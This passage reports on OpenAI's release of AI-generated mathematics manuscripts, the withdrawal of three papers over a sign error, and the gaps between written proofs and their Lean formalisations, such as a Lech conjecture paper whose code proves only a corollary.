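OpenAI's recent mathematics came with a less complete set of checks. On 6 October 2026 it published 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, and about 45% came with Lean code. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), OpenAI withdrew three the next day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code, and a complete Lean proof of their main theorems would almost certainly have exposed the error.

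The Lean code doesn't always cover a paper's main result, however, and OpenAI never said that it covered everything. Xena counts about 38 cases out of 290 in which the code doesn't even state the main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only one of the paper's corollaries.

Even when the Lean code proves the main theorem, the written proof may differ from it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) found that one estimate in OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes problem is stronger than the corresponding estimate in Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen, who led the study, still thinks the Lean code solves the problem. OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. A reader can therefore rely on the result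 but not on every step of the paper. Tags like those in Mei and Douglas's library could make this clear if they recorded which theorem the Lean code proves and whether anyone has compared its statement and proof with the written version.
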